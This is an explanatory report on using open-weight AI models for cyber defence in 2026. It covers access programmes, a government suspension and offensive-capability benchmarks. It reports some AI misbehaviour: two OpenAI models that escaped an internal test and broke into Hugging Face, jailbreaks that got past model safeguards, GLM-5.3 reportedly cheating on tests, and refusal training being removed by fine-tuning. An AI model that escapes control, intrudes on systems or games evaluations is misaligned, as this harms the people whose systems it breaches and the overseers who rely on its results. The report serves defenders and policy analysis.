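# Open-weight AI models in cyber defence: when they help security teams against AI-enabled attacks and when they do not

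## What open-weight models are and why defenders want them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the billions of numerical parameters it learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Security teams use open-weight models to read logs, look for flaws in code and investigate break-ins, much as they use commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Interest in open-weight models grew during 2026, as AI systems became able to carry out intrusions with little human help while companies limited the strongest commercial models for security work to approved organisations. Most of the leading open-weight models that year came from Chinese companies, chiefly Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

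"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires a developer to release the training code and detailed information about the training data. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that most open-weight models do not meet this definition, because their developers withhold datasets or training methods. A team can therefore run and alter such a model but cannot inspect what went into it. A model that is free to download can also come with licence conditions and heavy hardware requirements. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 does not carry the permissive MIT licence, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, puts the minimum for running it at 217 GB, far more than the graphics card in an ordinary workstation can hold.

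### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The alternative is a hosted model, which users reach only through its provider's service. Every request and answer passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can add guardrails. It can screen requests and answers for harmful content with filters called classifiers, monitor accounts, and ban people who misuse the service. Another guardrail, refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and is the only one of these contained in the weights.

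Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find ways around them, control who has access, or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). These losses are permanent because copies keep circulating on private machines. De Gregorio adds that investigators will struggle to trace an attack back to a particular model, since its user can switch off any watermark and keeps the only records. The downloaded model retains its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can usually undo it with some fine-tuning, which is further training on examples they choose.

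The remaining safeguards have been weak in tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but complied when testers asked again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so that comparison deserves some caution, though AISI's experience with V4-Pro is consistent with it. Moonshot instead reduced the offensive ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Restoring a removed ability is at least harder than getting past a refusal. But the model still did very well when AISI later tested it on simulated attacks, so it kept much of its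 offensive ability.

The same facts are advantages for a defender. A security team can host the model privately, so no data goes back to a provider, and can adapt the model to its own work. It pays only for computing, and nobody else can change or retire its copy of the model. There is also no provider's filter to wrongly flag the team's work as criminal.

A model by itself only turns text into more text, so engineers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, divides the work and checks the output. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. A model working this way is called an agent, and a harness can run hundreds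 of them in parallel. Booz Allen, a consultancy that tests models on offensive work, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that tests should measure the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy, because testing a model in isolation understates the risk. The whole system matters in defence too, where a mediocre model in a well-built harness may serve a team better than a stronger model with poor tools.

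### The defender's work and the attacker's

Defenders and attackers both search for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that someone can use to break its security, and they often use the same methods. Defenders want to repair the flaws, while attackers also need an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw. A model can be better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, or the reverse. According to Z.ai's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%), but it trailed both at exploitation. That suits defenders fairly well, although they sometimes need an exploit too, to prove that a suspected flaw is real.

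After a flaw is found, programmers write and publish a fix, and users install it, sometimes much later. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and users receiving it. This gap is dangerous because anyone who reads the fix closely can see where the flaw was. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected capable models to shorten the time from discovery to exploitation, and predicted more attacks on vulnerabilities that were already known but not yet patched. If so, defenders who use AI to find flaws faster also need to install fixes faster, which is the harder task.

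In the usual attack, as Booz Allen describes it, an intruder scans the target, gains entry, secures a foothold, collects passwords and other credentials, acquires higher privileges, moves to further machines and finally reaches the objective, typically control of the network. Most of these steps leave traces in logs, and defenders use monitoring software to turn suspicious traces into alerts. There are usually far more alerts than people can read, so defenders need alert triage, which is sorting the alerts that need investigation from those that do not. Hugging Face, the platform where much of the software industry shares AI models and data, was using a language model for part of this triage when it caught an intruder in July 2026, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

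Incident response begins once an alert proves real. The team contains the intrusion, works out what the intruder touched, replaces stolen credentials and rebuilds the affected machines. AI can help at each stage. De Gregorio lists detection, response and code analysis among AI's defensive uses, but warns that false alarms can overwhelm the people who handle them.

### The access argument

The case for open-weight models in defence rests mostly on access. Siddharth Yadav makes it at greatest length in an article for the think tank ORF Middle East, which concludes that open models should be "the foundation of cyber defence, rather than a fallback". The argument runs as follows:

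1. Attackers use capable AI, and no provider's rules restrain them.
2. Defenders need comparable tools to keep pace.
3. The best hosted tools are rationed to approved organisations, or their guardrails block security work.
4. Open-weight models are good enough, and easy enough to obtain and run, to fill the gap.

Yadav adds that no one drawing up a list of approved organisations can predict who the next victim will be. Z.ai, which has a commercial interest, made a similar case when it launched GLM-5.3. It argued that advanced defensive tools should also be available to smaller security teams and developers of open-source software, instead of staying under the control of a few closed-model companies, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

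All four premises are empirical, but some are better supported than others. Attackers certainly use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence of it in real attacks, drawn largely from AI companies' own security analyses. What attackers use it for is less clear. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria sees them improving phishing messages, cloning websites and running parts of an attack, but in September he had seen little sign that they were routinely using AI to discover new vulnerabilities, since years-old flaws still worked well enough for them (*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, 2026). The intruder in the Hugging Face case, which advocates of open models often cite, turned out to be a pair of OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test in which OpenAI had switched off their safety filters. The case is therefore rather weak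 evidence about what criminals have, though it is good evidence of what an unrestricted agent can do.

The second premise probably needs the most scrutiny, though it gets the least. Hugging Face reported that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, which is valuable in an emergency. But a company breached through a three-year-old flaw needed the update more than it needed a model. The premise also depends heavily on the word "comparable". Reading logs quickly may not take the same model as breaking into a network, so the best tool for an attacker may not be the best one for a defender.

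Limits on who can use some models are easy to document. Anthropic distributes Mythos 5 to roughly 150 approved organisations, by ORF Middle East's count, and *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to authorised security researchers. It is harder to establish how often the guardrails of ordinary hosted models obstruct defensive work. They did at Hugging Face, on material full of live attack code, but one such case is not enough to estimate the frequency.

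Most of the available measurements relevant to the fourth premise concern offensive skill. They express it as a capability lag, which is how many months earlier the best closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. In July AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven months on Epoch's own index. A lag of half a year would not trouble many security teams if it held for their own tasks, but these tests were not designed to show whether it does.

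Even if every premise holds, the argument could support two different conclusions, which people often confuse. The first is that a particular team should use an open-weight model that already exists, which attackers can download whatever the team decides. The second is that developers should publish the weights of models that are good at hacking, and that decision has to take into account how much publication would help attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's own disclosure drew only the first conclusion. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and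 ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and said explicitly that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### The events of 2026

The argument took its present shape within a few months:

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, withholds it from commercial release and gives it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.
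- June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, judged probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, though well short of the best closed American ones.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, and five days later OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.
- 14 August: Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported; the weights appear on 28 August.
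- Mid-August: suspected Chinese actors reportedly use autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country, according to Booz Allen.
- 17 September: CAISI publishes an assessment of GLM-5.3 that describes it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report.
- November: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a month after announcing the model.

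Kimi K3.1 Pro now has the best claim to lead the open-weight models on security work. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new cyber ranges, which are simulated corporate networks for testing autonomous attacks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on the easiest range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With only ten attempts each, that difference is too small to rank one above the other. Neither model completed the hardest range, which two newer OpenAI models had completed, and none of the networks had human defenders.

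Which open-weight model leads depends on the test, however. Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), updated in late November, tests models on 100 web and software-interface exercises. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 21, one fewer than the top-placed Claude Opus 5. The lead also changes quickly. CAISI found in July that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, and GLM-5.3 came out a month later. A team that builds its tools tightly around this winter's leading model will probably want to replace that model by the summer.

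## Choosing between a hosted model, a vetted-access programme and a model run in-house

A security team can get help from AI in three ways. It can pay for an ordinary hosted model, with the guardrails every customer gets. It can apply to a vetted-access programme, in which a provider checks who the team is and then gives it a hosted model that refuses fewer security requests. Or it can run an open-weight model in-house, on its own machines or rented servers. Many teams will want two of these, because the options fail in different circumstances.

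Ordinary hosted models permit more defensive work than the argument about refusals might suggest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for its vetted-access scheme, lists code review, repairing known flaws and alert triage as work that needs no approval. OpenAI publishes a similar list for unapproved users. Defensive work that resembles an attack may still be interrupted. In October Anthropic warned customers that its filters might interrupt malware analysis and attempts to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it.

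Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its general models block "most cyber work", which seems hard to reconcile with the help page. A team can measure the effect on its own work by running a sample of last month's tasks through a hosted model and counting the refusals.

| | Ordinary hosted model | Vetted-access programme | Open-weight model in-house |
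|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Allows code review and alert triage; may block malware analysis and exploit work | Fewer, but some remain even for approved work | Few, and the team can usually remove them |
| Confidentiality | Data goes to the provider | Data goes to the provider, which normally keeps it to check for misuse | Data stays on machines the team controls |
| Capability | Strongest general models, held back on security tasks | Strongest models, though not in every tier | Some months behind on most offensive tests |
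| Cost | Payment by use or subscription | The same, plus the work of meeting security requirements | Hardware or rented servers, plus staff to run them |
| Dependence on the provider | Provider or government can withdraw the model | The same, and the provider can also revoke approval | Nobody can switch off the team's copy |
| Speed in an emergency | Immediate, for whatever the filters allow | Immediate if already approved; otherwise days or weeks | Immediate if already installed and tested; otherwise slow |

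Cost is the least certain part of the comparison. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, cites evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 did well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at half the cost. That figure is unlikely to include the salaries of the staff who maintain the servers. Whether in-house hardware is worth buying also depends on how often it is used. A company that scans its code every night keeps its hardware busy, while a hospital that investigates one serious incident a year would pay for a machine that is mostly idle.

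### How vetted access works

Anthropic's Project Glasswing started in April with roughly 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in more than 15 countries. The total is about 200 if all the new partners met the security requirements; ORF Middle East's figure of 150 probably counts only the second group. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The second group added organisations in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access.

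A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic merged it with Glasswing on 6 October to form a programme with three tiers. Glasswing members move into the top tier. The change matters most in the bottom tier, because independent researchers can now apply for a Mythos model, which only selected partners could use in spring.

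OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. It admitted more people from early on. In April OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief. Those figures were targets, and neither company gives a membership total in its current terms.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Models with fewer refusals |
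|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks to test systems, exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids | The same |
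| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Advanced authorised testing, vulnerability research | Also GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

As the last column shows, a team with only Blue approval gets OpenAI's standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest large model, and must go back to GPT-6 Sol or Luna to get fewer refusals. Individuals cannot apply for Red. An approved defender can therefore still be using an older model, which has less of an advantage over an open-weight one. Anthropic's lowest tier does not have this limitation because it includes Mythos 5.2.

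Identity checks resemble those for opening a bank account. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication. They also confirm that they replace their API keys, the passwords that let software use the service, at least every seven days. From 15 December, even users in the lowest tier must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys.

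Applicants to the upper tiers need evidence of professional standing. An in-house team of testers can offer, for example, its organisation's recognised security certificate and its members' qualifications. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and does not accept a passkey stored on a phone.

Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days and for its middle tier within two weeks, though heavy demand is currently delaying middle-tier replies. It sets no target for the top tier, where it reviews each applicant with the US government. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, though this was in the scheme's early weeks.

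Approved users can do more with the model, but Anthropic still forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their filters will sometimes block permitted work. An administrator may have to turn on the less restricted mode for the right people, and OpenAI users may also have to select it for each request. A team that first learns this during an incident will lose time.

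Anthropic requires members of its vetted-access programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff review conversations that automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from retention for its strongest models can keep that exemption, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI treats data deletion separately from Daybreak approval. A team handling a victim's stolen files may make its choice based on these terms before it considers the models' capabilities.

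Both companies also restrict work done for clients. Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs further permission to serve clients, who may then receive finished reports but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI bars customer-facing use under Daybreak and directs companies that want it to a partner programme. Anyone building a security product that customers prompt directly therefore has good reason to consider an open-weight model, even if a hosted one is stronger.

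### Which defenders the programmes miss

Small firms had the clearest reason to complain in the first half of the year. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* concluded around the end of June that high usage costs and changing access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the most advanced American models consistently. The October tiers address part of this problem, since a two-person company can now apply on an ordinary paid plan and may hear back within two days.

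Small organisations can also use a restricted model without operating it themselves. Anthropic has put Claude Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published in August). In October Anthropic (2026) added free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure, starting with power, water, transport and government systems. The remaining obstacles are mostly administrative. An organisation has to know that the programme exists, apply before there is a crisis and replace its API keys with something safer, and the firms that most need help often have nobody to do this.

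Foreign organisations may also be refused access because of where they are based, which they cannot change by improving their security. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, reports that until October only some verified US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. This is a secondary source, but Anthropic's own criteria also suggest that location matters. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access as possible reasons for refusal. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

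Yadav argued that no list of approved organisations can predict who the victims will be. Open applications help only those who apply early. According to Aspen Digital, an intruder was inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and hosted models blocked the company's requests during its July investigation. Under today's two-day target for answering applications, a team that applied at the first sign of such an intrusion might get its answer as the intruder was finishing.

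An intrusion can also cut a team off from a vetted-access model. Approval is tied to particular accounts and, in Anthropic's upper tiers, to devices that the organisation controls. The team may have to lock those accounts or disconnect those devices once it suspects that its passwords have been stolen. OpenAI makes individual users wait 48 hours if they have to recover an account with a recovery key. An in-house model avoids the problem only if the team keeps it off the network that the intruder has entered.

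### The suspension of June 2026

Customers can suddenly lose access to a hosted model. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive forbidding any foreign national to use Fable 5, its strongest generally available model, or the restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had issued the directive under its export-control powers.

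The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a great deal to lose in the dispute. If the account is accurate, the government withdrew the model partly because of a request that defenders make every day.

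Access came back in stages. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but Fable 5 stayed off. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes this to security commitments Anthropic had made, and reports that Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. Customers had been without it for nearly three weeks.

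Anthropic's other models kept working during the suspension, so a team that could switch to Opus lost some capability and perhaps spent a weekend reconfiguring its tools. A team whose tools depended on Fable 5 alone lost access to its model without notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would be awkward for a multinational security team, because the analyst on night duty may not be allowed to use the model.

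Aspen Digital concludes that organisations must now plan for a government or provider cutting off their access to the strongest models. An open-weight model is the obvious backup because it can't be switched off, but its use could still be banned. Aspen Digital also notes that in mid-July the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Under such a ban, a hospital or government contractor would have to stop using its copy.

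### The case for basic measures first

Many security specialists think this choice distracts organisations from more useful work. In Verizon's 2026 review of data breaches, cited by Axios, at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability. A better tool for finding software flaws would probably have made little difference in the rest. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC recommends that companies set stricter limits on who can reach which data, manage user accounts better and establish a working routine for dealing with vulnerabilities, whether or not they have access to an advanced model.

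Companies often find it harder to fix vulnerabilities than to find them. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. Todd reports the same view from experts responding to the October expansion in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Models that anyone can buy also find enough flaws to keep most teams busy. Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies worried about missing out on Mythos could run an ordinary GPT, Claude or Gemini model over their code and find plenty of vulnerabilities. Axios also points to Aisle, a security company that combines commercial models with fine-tuned open-weight ones. Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used open-source tool, while Mythos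 Preview found one. This suggests that a good harness can make up for a weaker model, but one batch of flaws from one project is weak evidence for ranking the two, particularly as the comparison does not show how much effort went into each search.

Staff are the other constraint. Many defenders have never done vulnerability research, as Aspen Digital points out, so they have no basis for judging a model's output. This favours hosted models over in-house ones. A provider maintains the service, replaces old models and watches for misuse, so it may notice when a thief starts using a customer's account. A team that runs its own model has to do all of this itself, and an unmonitored model with few refusals is very useful to an intruder who finds it.

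Most of this is right, and for most organisations it should decide what they spend on first. But the argument shows less about open-weight models than it first appears to. If a team can manage without the strongest model, an open-weight model may be good enough, as may an ordinary hosted one, and Aisle uses both. Basic measures make intrusions less likely, which is worth more than any model, but a team investigating an intrusion still needs another tool if its hosted model refuses to read the intruder's code.

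### Three cases

A hospital with two security staff, who are also responsible for medical devices and a backlog of updates, should not run a model itself. Looking after one would take time from updates, account security and backups, which protect patients more. An ordinary hosted model can help the staff sort alerts and explain unfamiliar log entries, provided the hospital's contract covers any patient data in those logs. They should apply for Anthropic's lowest tier or Daybreak Blue now, before an incident, and sign an agreement with an incident-response firm. That firm should be the one with an in-house model, so the most useful question to ask it is what it will use if a hosted model refuses. Anthropic's top tier is not worth pursuing, since running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for it.

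A software company with private code has more options. Suppose it employs 150 programmers and stores its code with a commercial cloud provider. It has already accepted that an outside company holds the code, and a hosted model would add one more. Hosted models also generally allow a company to review its own code. It should therefore start with a hosted model and add vetted access if refusals hinder its attempts to prove that flaws are real. Some of the code may belong to customers whose contracts forbid sharing it, or the company may not accept the model provider's retention terms for its most valuable code. To keep that code private, it should run an open-weight model in-house and accept a somewhat weaker search. If most of the code is restricted, it should use the in-house model for all of it, because running two systems makes little sense.

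The national response team, a government unit that helps organisations across a country through serious intrusions, has the strongest case for an open-weight model. It works daily with live attack code, the material most likely to trigger a filter. The evidence it handles belongs to victims, who may not have agreed to let a foreign company retain it. Helping those victims may well count as work for others under Anthropic's rules, which would require further approval, and close ties to the police or intelligence services could count against the team. A team outside the United States also faces the risk of another order like June's.

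Such a team should keep an open-weight model installed and tested on an isolated network, with staff who practise using it. It should still apply to both vetted programmes, because the strongest hosted models will sometimes solve problems its own model cannot, and some cases involve no secret material. An American team could reasonably rely more on the hosted models, because an order against foreign nationals is less of a threat to it, but it would still need the in-house model for evidence it is not allowed to send to anyone.

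## Testing whether an open-weight model is good enough

A team that wants to run a model in-house has to find out whether the model can do the team's work. It can start with published scores, most of which come from short security exercises, simulated networks, or benchmarks (standard test sets) made from real software flaws. Nearly all of these scores measure skill at attacking. One likely reason is that it is easy to check whether an attack has crashed a program, while someone has to read an incident report to judge whether it is right.

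### What the tests ask of a model

Short tasks are mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's suite of 96 short tasks covers vulnerability research, web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its source code. CAISI uses 285 difficult exercises from a training platform at Arizona State University, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A good score shows that a model knows the techniques, but not that it can tell a flawed program from a sound one, because every exercise has a solution. An average over all the tasks also doesn't show how well a model does at reverse engineering, which a team that takes malware apart needs far more than web attacks.

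A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can complete an entire attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a connection to the network and works through a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its score is the number of steps it completes. A low score is hard to interpret because a model that stalls may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of its plan. Either would be a bad sign for using the model in investigations, which are also long and involve many steps.

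CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In the usual version of the test, the model receives a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the repaired version of the program does not crash on the same input. Scores depend heavily on how much information the model gets. Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same agent, using OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, solved 3.45% of the tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. A CyberGym score therefore means little unless the developer also states how much information the model received.

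ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, starts at a later stage. The model gets 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and their patches. For each flaw, it builds the most powerful exploit it can and earns up to 16 points. Reproducing a crash earns the fewest points, and running code of the model's choosing, which can give an attacker control of the target, earns the most. ExploitGym is broader, with nearly 900 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and it gives credit only for running such code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that ExploitGym switches off the standard protections that ExploitBench leaves on, so an exploit that succeeds there might not work on a normal installation.

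CyberGym's task is close to the work of a software company that receives many bug reports and needs to confirm them. ExploitBench is more useful to a team that has to show how serious a flaw is. Neither benchmark gives much evidence of how well a model finds flaws that nobody has reported, which is what many buyers want it to do.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI's July study compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 of the short tasks. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, and the 8 hardest normally require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure and bill for a model's text.) At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's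 GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

The open-weight models did somewhat worse on the simulated network, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about where Opus 4.5 had, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for security even when new. AISI used these results to estimate a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort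 to get the best performance from them.

CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2, placing its security ability level with Opus 4.6. The individual scores vary much more than this estimate suggests:

| Test, score in % | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
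| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Mythos Preview scored much higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but lower on capture-the-flag exercises. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' filters switched off. Teams without vetted access do not get these versions, so for them the closed models' practical lead on exploit work is smaller than in the table, and it disappears when a filter blocks the task.

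Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an improvement on GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, it averaged 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole network once in ten attempts. But it never used any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws to run its own code, while the best closed models did so with 20 on average. CAISI's earlier report put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 21.4% rather than 24%, so differences of two or three points between publications are too small to guide a buyer's choice.

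GLM-5.3 made a larger jump. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). In independent testing, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write exploits had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), while Barry puts it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. The index combines benchmarks into one score, and in June it used about fifteen, most of which tested exploit writing. The two estimates rest on different tests, so it is not surprising that they differ, and a buyer could reasonably assume a lag of about half a year.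 Both predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026, so they may be further behind in security.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In those three it moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical. Epoch AI lists a score of 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same family of tests. This is not comparable with GLM-5.3's three in 13, or 23%,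 because the Mythos figure is the share of all runs that succeeded, whereas Irregular counted a scenario for GLM-5.3 after a single success. GLM-5.3's share of successful runs could be much lower than 23%.

### Why a near-equal score and a lag can both be true

GLM-5.3 can narrowly lead the best closed models on CyberGym, by Z.ai's own figures, and still be several months behind them, mainly because the best models are already close to the highest score the test allows, so a stronger model can't pull far ahead. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, and found that about 5% of its software flaws are described too vaguely to work from. According to Anthropic, leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time if a crash through any flaw counts, so many of their remaining failures are probably crashes through the wrong flaw, which the instructions do not clearly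 forbid.

The gap reappears on harder tests, including Z.ai's own. With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 181 for Fable 5 and 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures reproduced by Noze. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also notes that the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. Who ran the test also matters, and four days after the launch GLM-5.3 was not yet on the public leaderboard that CyberGym's maintainers keep. Z.ai's earlier entries there used Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, so those scores measure the model and harness together, and a team with a different harness may not reproduce them.

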